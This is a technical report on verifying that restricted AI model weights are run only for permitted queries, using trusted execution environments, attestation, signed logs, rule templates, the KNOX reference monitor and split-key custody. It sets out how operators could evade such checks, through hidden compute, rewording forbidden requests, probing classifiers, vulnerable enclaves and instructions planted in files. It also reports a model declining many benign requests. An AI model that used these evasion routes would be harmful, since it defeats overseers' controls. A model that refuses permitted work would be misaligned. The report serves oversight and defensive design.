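# Attested inference logs: verifying that restricted AI weights are run only for permitted queries

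## What must be shown, and what evidence is available

An attested inference log is a record of the queries that an AI model has answered, signed so that an outsider can check it. With such a log, one party can keep a dangerous model after promising to limit its use, and another party can check whether the promise is kept. The promise may come from a treaty, a regulator's licence or an ordinary contract. Verification is difficult in every case because the model still works and therefore has to be monitored.

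A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. Inference is running the model on an input to get an output. Inspecting a weights file can't show how it has been used, because the file keeps no record of use and the same weights can help either a hospital or a thief find security holes in the hospital's software. Restricted weights here are weights that may be run only for stated purposes. An approved query is an input, along with its settings and any tools the model may call, that the restriction allows the model to answer. The operator, called the "prover" in much of the literature, runs the hardware and is the party being checked. The verifier is the outside party who needs to be convinced.

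Laboratories already restrict some models under their own policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this practice selective access, in which the companies sell their strongest cyber capabilities and help decide which defenders may have them. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, "Critical" under its own safety framework and opened it to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. For partner firms that use such models on behalf of clients, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight among the possible safeguards. Records of this sort help the company check its customers, but an outsider would need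 different evidence to check the company.

Software around the weights often enforces the restriction. For example, TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* that Anthropic's Fable 5, meant for the public, and Mythos 5, meant for selected users, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A verifier who knew only that this model had run would not know which product had answered.

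Governments have intervened, but so far in the release, access and training of models rather than in verifying what they are run for. The US executive order of June 2026 set up vetting for up to 30 days before a model's release, and *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that developers take part voluntarily. A separate order that month barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone, so it did not have to show who was querying them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US order and a non-statutory British code. All three attach duties to the computing power used for training, and none to inference. The comparison omits US state laws, so it is not conclusive, but outside proof of what a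 model was run for appears for now to be a proposal and not a legal requirement.

The gap would matter more if laboratories stopped releasing their strongest models, because those models would have no customers who might notice misuse. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside both companies over keeping future models for internal use only.

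### A running example

The following figures are illustrative and describe no actual product. Take one server with eight accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 30% of the peak:

8 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 2.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

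The model uses 10^11 parameters (individual weights) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token requires 2 × 10^11 operations. Dividing the server's operations per second by this number gives 12,000 tokens a second, or a little over a billion a day. At 1,000 tokens per query, including input and output, the server processes roughly one million queries a day.

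A server that answers a million queries a day uses about a twelfth of a second of its capacity on each one, though the user waits longer because the server works on many queries at once. Inspectors can't read anywhere near that many queries, and a single query uses so little capacity that it would be easy to hide.

### Accuracy, adherence and completeness

Suppose the operator of this server hands over a day's log with a million entries. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, usefully divides the verifier's task into three claims to check. *Accuracy* means that, for each entry, the named model produced the recorded output from the recorded input. *Adherence* means that the rule allowed each query. *Completeness* means that the log includes every run of the restricted weights.

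Any of these can fail while the others hold. An accurate entry may record a forbidden query. An entry that shows a harmless query may be fabricated to account for time spent on another job. Even if a log contains a million accurate entries for harmless queries, another ten thousand queries may be missing from it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, makes nearly the same distinctions, but usefully divides completeness by place. The verifier must account for all use of the data centres it knows about, and must also satisfy itself that there are no hidden ones. These tasks need quite different methods, because a meter on a known machine does not help find an unknown one. On adherence, Baker and colleagues caution that a verifier may establish that an operator followed a technical rule to the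 letter, yet the rule may still miss the danger it was meant to address.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to show because it is a negative claim, that no further entries exist. The operator can show that an entry is accurate by producing the input, the output and the model, but it has nothing to produce that would show no entry is missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes the same problem for states. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove it lacks one it must offer a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and may still leave doubt. Inspectors in other fields also face this problem. They start from declarations, which are finite and concrete, and look separately for omissions and contradictions.

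Harack and colleagues add a third resource, the finite supply of computing power. If the verifier knows how much work a machine can do and can account for most of it, the remainder is an upper limit on what the operator has concealed. This argument is sound for known machines (secretly made chips would escape it), but its value depends on how much computing a violation needs. For training, Gloria Z roughly calculates that in a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An inspector of training runs can therefore leave a little computing unaccounted for. An inspector of queries can leave almost none, because a hidden 1% on the example server comes to about ten thousand queries a day, and even one forbidden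 query may be too many. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so their results may not apply to a rule about individual queries.

Counting operations therefore cannot be enough for restricted weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor all copies of a deployed model because the verifier must know of every run. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which the verifier then watches closely. A related method encrypts the weights and releases the key only to approved software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, in which the verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator later shows that its declared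 work matches this traffic. This suits a rule about queries better than a power meter does, because even a small query and its answer must appear in the traffic.

### Who distrusts whom

A log that is good evidence of one operator's compliance can be nearly worthless for another, depending on what the operator can do to the machines and how much it would gain by cheating. This report refers repeatedly to three cases.

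In the *commercial case*, a customer checks a host. The customer may be a developer that has placed restricted weights on rented machines and wants to know that the host runs them only as the contract allows. Chip makers built confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a program from the machine's owner, for roughly this situation. Gloria Z describes the adversary as a dishonest provider that wants to cut corners commercially. Such a host did not make the chips, and locked cages and cameras partly deter rogue employees from probing the hardware. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have published similar designs for private AI services, in which the user's software checks the server before sending anything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers that confidential computing already works for low-sensitivity computations, at limited scale, on recent NVIDIA chips.

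In the *regulatory case*, a regulator oversees a developer that runs its own machines. Ansari treats the developer of a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it as separate possible adversaries. Here the developer and the deployer are one company, which wrote the serving software, owns the building and employs the staff with physical access to the machines. The regulator can legally demand entry. The likely opponent is a covert adversary, an operator willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so a fair chance of detection may be enough to deter it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres today, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale of audit assurance from Brundage and colleagues, whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive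 testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues called this level of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

In the *treaty case*, a state checks a rival state. The operator may have had the chips for years before any inspector arrives, may have influence over the firm that made them, and has an intelligence service. The operator also fears that the verifier will use inspections to steal weights or secrets. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors partly because he feared that their findings about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. An innocent state may therefore refuse access too, so verification has to rely on evidence that the state can give without unacceptable risk to its weights or secrets.

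Two assessments imply that a treaty signed now could not rely on the chips alone, though they differ on how far the treaty case is from a solution. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and outline six largely independent layers of verification, but they also expect that an operator could bypass the technical layers until much more research is done.

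### The tools

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same data always give the same value, and for hash functions still considered secure, nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. A verifier who holds only this value can therefore recognise a weights file of hundreds of gigabytes. However, Gloria Z points out that if a scheme hashes the weights too early in the loading process, or doesn't specify their order precisely, two quite different models could have the same hash.

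A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data now and reveal them later. The operator joins the data x to a random number r and hands over only the hash, H(r, x). The operator cannot change x afterwards, because the hash would no longer match. Prompts are often guessable, so without r anyone could hash a list of likely prompts and look for a match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* bases its verification scheme on commitments. The operator stores the readable evidence, and the verifier later picks a random part of it for examination in a secure facility.

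A signer uses a secret key to create a *digital signature* for a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the record has not changed since. It does not show that the record is true, because an operator can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. If the operator's signature is the only evidence for a log, a verifier must still trust the operator to make truthful entries.

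A *trusted execution environment* (TEE, also called an enclave) is an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what is inside. It is meant to remove the need to rely on the operator's word. On an ordinary rented server, the software that manages the virtual machines can read their memory. In a common TEE design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key where no software can reach it. Large models also need GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which the processor and the GPU exchange only encrypted data.

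*Attestation* is how a TEE gives a remote verifier evidence of what software it has loaded. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads to produce a measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number so that the operator cannot replay an old answer. The chip returns the measurement and the number in a report signed with a key held in the hardware, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer. The verifier then compares the measurement with that of software it has examined and approved. If these checks pass, the verifier knows that a genuine chip started the approved program. The report does not cover what else is running in the building, or even on the same machine, where the operator can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one. The conclusion also depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware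 and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge reports, and an operator who owns the chip has plenty of time to attempt the extraction.

A *zero-knowledge proof* needs no trusted chip. It mathematically convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and the statement can be that a committed model, given a committed input, produced a certain output. Gloria Z puts the slowdown for inference at several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold slowdown would reduce the example server from a million queries a day to about a thousand.

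Most of these tools help verify accuracy. Attestation also helps verify adherence if the approved program refuses forbidden queries. None of them establishes completeness by itself, so the verifier has to look beyond the operator's chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits by people as one of four routes to verification, and the six layers of Baker and colleagues include taps on network cables, sensors for power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. A whistleblower, for example, can report an undeclared server, which signatures from declared servers cannot reveal.

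## Writing the permitted-use rule so that software can check it

To check adherence, a verifier needs a rule that a program can apply to every query. "Defensive security work only" is not such a rule, but people often write rules like it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers give Anthropic's coding assistant in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions, and looked for a built-in control that could enforce each one. An automated classifier found controls for 16.6% of the rules, but by human annotators' stricter standard the figure was only 4.4%. Treaty drafters would presumably word their rules more carefully than most developers, but they would also have to translate those rules into settings that software can enforce.

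### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a *fixed list*. The verifier and the operator agree on, say, 10,000 inputs, and the serving software runs the model only if the hash of a request is on the list. If the log is accurate, anyone who holds the list can confirm that every logged query is on it. The verifier has to trust only the people who drew up the list, but they must have foreseen what the model would answer. The operator has very little room to steer the model, since a choice among 10,000 inputs carries about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), less than three random letters. A fixed list suits safety tests and other jobs that repeat the same questions, but it rules out nearly everything else people want a capable model for.

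A second kind of rule requires an approving body to *sign inputs in advance*, and the software checks the signature before it runs the model. The signature should cover the whole request, an expiry date and a single-use serial number. Without the serial number, the operator could run one approved query repeatedly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for chips with a built-in security processor, which would refuse certain computations unless the operator held an unexpired licence signed by an authority. Gloria Z adds that a separate authorisation module could issue the signature, so that neither the service provider nor the auditor needs to link a person's identity to their queries.

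A log of signed inputs shows that the approving body's key signed each one, but not that the body judged well or that nobody stole the key. The operator also takes a risk, because the body sees its queries and can halt its work by withholding signatures. A rival state is unlikely to accept that. Human review would also require a large staff. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each query can approve 240 in an eight-hour day, so the example server's million daily queries would need more than 4,000 reviewers. The body could sign automatically, but then the signing software would decide which queries are permitted, and the verifier would have to examine that software instead.

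A *template* fixes a query's wording except for gaps that accept only listed values. Suppose a hospital uses restricted weights to look for flaws in its own software. The template might be "check file F for flaw type T and report in format R", with 1,000 files whose hashes the hospital has signed, 20 flaw types and five formats. The example server could answer all 100,000 possible queries in about two and a half hours, so the verifier could try every one before approving the template. The verifier can then use the log to check that each query fitted the template, but has to trust whoever wrote the template and whoever maintains the lists of values. Templates allow much more work than a fixed list, but only the kinds of work that someone planned for.

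Templates tend to fail because a field allows more than it appears to. A field for "text of up to 2,000 characters" admits almost any request, and a source file can contain a comment with instructions for the model. All four providers in Ansari's survey already offer tools whose arguments must follow a declared structure. Checking that structure can confirm that a field holds text, but not that the text is harmless.

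The fourth kind of rule allows *free text that a classifier has approved*. A classifier is a separate model that reads the request, and often the answer, and returns a verdict. This kind of rule allows the most useful work, and companies mostly guard their public products this way. It also gives the weakest evidence, because the verifier can learn from the log only that a particular classifier, with a particular threshold, approved the text. The verifier must still trust the classifier's training and test results. In the regulatory case, the operator probably trained the classifier, and an operator with a copy can search privately for wordings that it approves.

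An agreement can combine these rules, such as templates for routine work and signatures for exceptions. Whichever rules it uses, the log should record the version that applied to each query, because rules loosen over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied shared collections of the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, and found that exceptions added to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. One exception covered an entire "Program Files" folder and stayed unchanged for three and a half years, despite a comment telling users to narrow it to the programs they had. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving a set of rules a fixed lifespan, after which the chip stops or falls back to a stricter set.

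### What the rule has to cover

A log that holds only a hash of the user's prompt can match an approved query while the model does something different, because the model's output also depends on the rest of its context. For example, the message "please continue" has the same hash in every conversation, whatever the model is being asked to continue.

Earlier turns of the conversation can give an innocent phrase a secret meaning, and so can the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that software places before the user's text. Retrieved documents can also contain instructions. Ansari found that the four providers log what their systems retrieve, but that the logs are not tamper-evident and the model itself writes the citations. Images need a guard that can read them. In tests reported in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), text-only classifiers blocked nothing that arrived as an image, harmful or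 harmless, although they could tell harmful from harmless content in text.

Tools such as a command line let a model carry out an attack on a network that it could otherwise only describe. Tool results also become part of the model's next input after the user has made the request, so an approving body can't sign that input in advance. The rule must therefore either restrict the tools and the sources they may read, or treat each new call to the model as a separate query.

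Sampling settings matter because a model picks each token partly at random. Suppose that the model refuses a certain question but gives a forbidden answer once in a thousand tries. If the settings let the operator draw 1,000 independent samples, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A rule can cap the number of samples and fix the degree of randomness, but a verifier can enforce these limits only if the log records both values.

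*Fine-tuning*, a short round of further training, can change the model without changing the file that the verifier knows. The operator can store the changes in an adapter, a small extra set of weights loaded alongside the originals, so the rule has to name every set of weights, including adapters. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model but that controls outside it can survive, which favours placing the gate in separate software.

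All of this can go into one hash:

h = H(rule version, weights, adapters, system prompt, conversation, documents, tools, settings).

The format must mark where each part ends. If the software joined the parts without these markers, an operator could move a sentence from the user's message into the system prompt and get the same hash. Gloria Z points out that the serving program's feature flags and start-up options can switch a check off, so the hardware's measurement has to cover them as well.

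*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a public wrapper program that runs inside a TEE, passes every input and response through a known guardrail, and returns an attestation containing a hash of the input and response. A user can then confirm that the guardrail ran on that exchange. The attestation does not identify the model or the system prompt, because the design deliberately keeps the developer's agent secret. That may be enough for a customer who cares only about the guardrail, but a verifier of restricted weights also needs to know which model and system prompt were used.

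### KNOX, a worked design

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a system that turns a request into a rule and enforces that rule at each step. They intended it for regulatory sandboxes, the isolated settings where EU law lets authorities observe an AI system before it goes on sale. KNOX mainly handles agents, which are models that call tools such as email or a command line.

When a request arrives, a planner model writes a manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order and the guards that apply to them. A second model, the executor, carries out the request. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and other outside material, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Each tool call it proposes goes to a *reference monitor*, a program that compares the call with the manifest and either runs it or blocks it.

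Three of the four guards are exact tests. The trajectory guard passes a call only if its hash equals that of the next call in the plan, so a call fails if it uses a different tool, changes the recipient or is out of order. The system-call guard restricts the executor's requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection, to those the planned tools need. The stop guard ends the run when it reaches a time or resource limit or receives an outside signal.

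The regulation guard applies privacy law, which a hash comparison cannot do. The prototype covers the EU's GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA. The monitor reduces each call to five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the ground for sending it. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead, a different provision would apply, even with the other four facts unchanged. A judge model uses the five facts and the text of the regulation to classify the call as "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". The monitor blocks non-compliant calls, and a person has to check those marked not applicable.

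For every decision, software inside the TEE signs a hash of the proposed call, the expected call, the guards and the verdict. If the judge took part, the signature also covers the five facts, the regulation, the judge's weights and its answer. Blocked calls get their own entries, and one hardware attestation covers the record of the whole run. A regulator can then confirm that this judge gave this answer about these facts. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure, but not prove, whether the answer was right.

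They tested KNOX on 400 cases across 40 simulated applications, with executors from three model families. The exact guards made no errors, with one qualification. A compromised tool can make system calls that never pass through the monitor, and in a 100-case test the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden system calls. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The judge did less well:

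| Executor | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

These rates come from at most 75 different cases of each kind, because the test counted only cases in which the executor sent the data. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, but that figure excludes the judge's computation and the overhead of running inside a TEE. Duddu and colleagues estimate the TEE overhead at under 7%, based on earlier benchmarks.

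For restricted weights, the main difficulty is that KNOX derives its plan from the user's own request. It assumes an attacker can tamper only with outside material. If the operator itself asks for something forbidden, the plan will contain the forbidden steps and the trajectory guard will allow them, leaving only the judge to stop them. For an ordinary chatbot, Duddu and colleagues would replace the manifest with a judge that reads inputs and outputs, which is in effect a classifier again. They also exclude physical attacks, and the attestation doesn't directly confirm that the operating-system restrictions for each request were in place. KNOX is good evidence that software can enforce an exact rule with little overhead, but someone other than the operator must supply that rule.

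### Reading the refusals

Duddu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require the share of blocked actions to stay below some threshold. Such a number is easy to misread when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of the example server's million daily queries are forbidden, and that a classifier catches 95% of forbidden queries and wrongly refuses 0.1% of permitted ones:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true refusals

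999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false refusals.

Fewer than 9% of the refusals are correct, and five forbidden queries get an answer. On a day with no forbidden queries, the classifier would still refuse about 1,000. A regulator who sees 1,095 refusals can't infer that anyone attempted misuse, because a rise in the false-refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would add about 100 refusals, roughly as many as the forbidden queries did.

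Real error rates vary much more than that. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly refused 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. At the GPQA rate, a server that handled only advanced chemistry would turn away about 260,000 harmless queries a day. Larger classifiers did better at the same level of robustness, and newer ones may have improved further. Still, a verifier needs to know the error rate on the kind of queries the operator actually receives, because a rate measured on different questions may be badly wrong.

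Leaving refusals out of the log would hide repeated attempts. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of being answered, an operator who tried 20 rewordings would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so the true figure could be well above or below this. A log of only answered queries would show one harmless-looking entry, while a full log would also show the failed attempts before it. The verifier could also estimate the false-refusal rate from a sample of the logged refusals.

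Refusals usually leave no record that an outsider can check. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for recording them. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. The system records each request as an attempt, and every attempt must have exactly one outcome: a denial, a generated answer or an error. A verifier can match attempts to outcomes and find any attempt that lacks one. Kamimura states that the service storing the records does not enforce this matching. A query that bypasses the logging software leaves no record of an attempt or an outcome.

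The outcomes may need finer divisions than these, because a refusal can come from the model instead of the gate. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxins but also with 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never declined. Declining was therefore correlated with danger, but it did not establish that a sequence was dangerous. Referrals to a human reviewer cause similar confusion. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a test run that caught 94.77% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals counted as blocks, but only 0.80% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.51% if they did not. A useful log would record separately whether the gate refused, the model declined or a person took over.

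### Text and purpose

All four kinds of rule test the text and settings of a request but can't test why somebody made it, so they can't distinguish a hospital from a thief who sends the same request. Petrie and colleagues point out that technical rules can separate good uses from bad ones only where the computation itself differs.

A rule can require outside evidence of purpose. It might require the owner of the software to sign a permission for each file, as the hospital did in the template above. Somebody at the hospital then judges the purpose, and the machine checks the signature. This excludes a thief who has no permission, but not a hospital employee who sells the results. People who later screen a sample of the queries may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. Petrie and colleagues would look to inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence for the context that chips lack.

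When the same text could serve a good or a bad purpose, the drafters have to allow it for both or forbid it for both. They could forbid working attack code and allow only repairs, but that would also block some legitimate security testing. Even then, a careful reader could use a repair to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the repair.

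## Releasing the weights only to approved software

A permitted-use rule does little good if the operator can load the weights into other software that ignores it. One remedy is to keep the weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to serving software that enforces the rule. The operator can still copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out a reference design for this. It mainly covers the commercial case, in which the developer wants to stop the host from reading its model. A regulator or a treaty body can reuse most of the design but has to change who holds the key.

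### Preparing the weights and the software

The developer encrypts the weights with a *data key*, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a separate key service. A server that wants to run the model sends the encrypted data key to this service, which decrypts it and returns it if the server qualifies. The service can replace the second key without re-encrypting hundreds of gigabytes of weights. However, if the data key leaks, anyone who has it can decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted with it.

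Encryption also does not protect copies made earlier. Training normally leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's own storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying these unencrypted copies as soon as the encrypted version exists or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a TEE so that even the developer never has a readable copy. A regulator can watch an operator delete a file but cannot tell from this whether other copies exist, so searching for undisclosed copies is a separate task.

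In the reference design, the serving software inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and answers queries. The operator can publish the loader because it contains no secrets. It also isn't tied to one model, so a verifier who has reviewed it once may not need to start again for the next model.

Publishing the source code isn't enough, because the hardware measures the compiled program, and whoever compiles it can add code that isn't in the source. A *reproducible build* solves this problem by fixing every tool and library so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. The verifier compiles the published source on its own machine, calculates the measurement and puts that value on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a build usually has three stages (compiling the program,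 packing it with its libraries, and turning the package into a TEE image) and that all of them must be reproducible.

According to Gloria Z, few projects achieve this. A common substitute is an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement of what it built and from which source. The verifier must then trust the build service. Another is to use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this takes skill and is more likely to miss something small.

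Commercial products are becoming more open. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish its full serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak customers' data. A verifier of restricted weights would instead read similar code to confirm that it logs every query.

### From power-on to the key

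A server starts in stages. Code built into the processor loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the serving program. Under *measured boot*, the machine hashes each component before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the components in order, each one updates the register like this:

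mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ)).

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on all the components and their order, and changing one byte of the kernel changes it completely. On AMD's processors for confidential virtual machines, the equivalent value is a hash of the machine's memory at launch. With measured boot, the operator can still start other software, but that software will have a different measurement and so won't qualify for the key.

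The release then takes five steps:

1. The serving program starts inside the TEE and asks the *key broker*, the service that controls the key, for permission to decrypt. The broker replies with a random number n, which it will accept only once.
2. The program generates a new pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key inside the TEE and passes the public key p, along with n, to the processor's security hardware.
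3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, the debug setting and the hash H(n, p). The program collects a signed report from each GPU as well.
4. The broker checks all the reports against the approved configuration.
5. If they match, the broker encrypts the data key with p and sends it to the program, which alone has the private key needed to read it.

The number n lets the broker check that the report is new. The operator could still pass on a genuine report from an honest server but ask the broker to send the key to a different machine. The broker therefore encrypts its reply with p, the public key in the report, so the other machine can't read it.

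Most of the difficulty lies in checking the reports. The broker has to follow each chip's certificates back to the manufacturer and confirm that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them. It must also reject firmware with known flaws and confirm that debugging is off, because a debugger can read the memory that the TEE is supposed to hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside a TEE.

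Versions with known flaws must also come off the approved list. Suppose version 1 of the serving software has a flaw that lets the operator read the weights, and version 2 fixes it. If the broker still accepts version 1's measurement, the operator can start the old version and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

When every check passes, the verifier has good evidence that this software started on this platform and that the key went to this particular launch. The checks don't show that the software does what it should. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, notes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if the approved program can export weights, the attested program can too. A correct attestation also doesn't rule out a second virtual machine on the same server.

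The second machine can run some other model, but it still can't decrypt the restricted weights without going through the broker. If no readable copy of the weights exists and nobody has stolen the key, the broker's records list every launch that could have used them, which is part of what completeness requires. The verifier also needs a record of each query, because the broker's records don't include queries and the example server answers about 30 million of them if it runs for thirty days after a single key release.

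### Models that need several GPUs

The processor's TEE doesn't automatically cover the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them. A GPU with its own confidential mode receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally and signs its own attestation. A GPU without this mode can be reserved for the processor's TEE, but data then travels to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this method "not airtight".

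A further problem is that large models do not fit in one GPU's memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, while an NVIDIA H100 has about 80 gigabytes of memory. The serving software therefore divides the weights among several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. Unless the links between the GPUs are encrypted, someone who taps them could read those results, and possibly the weights as they load. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover these links in their paper.

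NVIDIA has since extended the protected boundary on its Blackwell-based HGX B200 and B300 servers, which support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Each GPU has a signing key fused into it at the factory. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's and processor's reports against a list of known-good values before the server can receive a decryption key. The broker should require a report from every GPU that will hold part of the model, because one unprotected GPU would expose its share of the weights.

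A model too big for eight GPUs must also send data between servers. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, network connections between applications fall outside the protected boundary, and the applications have to set up their own secure channels. Each server would need to check the next server's attestation before sending it anything. Common formats for attestations are not settled. The Internet-Draft *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) cites a profile for combining processor and GPU attestations that is also still a draft.

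All this protection slows the server somewhat. The only Blackwell figures in this report come from the vendor, NVIDIA. It ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with confidential computing on and off. With inputs of about 1,000 tokens, turning it on reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the reduction was 1.0% to 3.6%. At the largest reduction, the example server would process about 75,000 fewer of its million daily queries.

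NVIDIA attributes most of the slowdown to a delay each time the processor sends work to a GPU, which affects small jobs more than large ones. This explanation fits the smaller slowdowns for long inputs. It fits the results for short inputs less well, because the slowdown there mostly grew as more requests ran together, when each job should have been larger. NVIDIA used serving software with special optimisations for confidential mode, so an operator with older software could see a larger slowdown. NVIDIA also listed the delay before the first token among its measurements but left it out of the published table.

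Even so, a loss of a few per cent is a weak reason to refuse attestation. The verifier may have more trouble with not knowing the exact loss than with the loss itself. If confidential mode might reduce output by anywhere from 2% to 7%, a verifier who looks only at a server's total output can't tell a normal slowdown from 5% of its capacity diverted to hidden work, which is about 50,000 queries a day on the example server.

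### Who should hold the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, under the developer's account. Anyone who takes over that account can edit the access policy and give themselves the key, and the provider may be able to do the same. The developer can instead use its own machine, which takes the provider out of key management, but building a secure key service and checking attestations correctly is difficult. The key service can also run inside a TEE, where it generates the key and never lets it out. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights in effect require this, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost if the service restarted.

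All three assume that the developer wants to protect its weights. In the regulatory case, the developer is the operator, the party being checked. If the key service runs on the operator's account or machine, the operator controls the key and could write a policy that releases it to any program. Running the service in a TEE hides the key from the operator's staff, but this helps little if the operator still decides which measurements are on the approved list. The verifier has to control that list, or at least be able to veto additions to it, wherever the key is stored.

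A simple solution is for the verifier to keep the key while the operator keeps the encrypted file. The operator then can't run the model outside approved software, and the verifier can't run it at all without the file. A regulator might find this acceptable, but a state whose rival held the key would worry that the rival could run the model if a spy copied the file. The rival could also switch the model off at any time by withholding the key.

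Shared custody reduces the first of these risks. To split a key k between two custodians, a program generates a random string r of the same length, gives r to one custodian and gives k ⊕ r to the other. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Each share alone is random noise, but applying ⊕ to the two shares gives back k. Each custodian checks the attestation independently and encrypts its share for the launch that produced the attestation, so the complete key exists only inside the approved program. The key must also be split inside a TEE, or whoever splits it could keep k.

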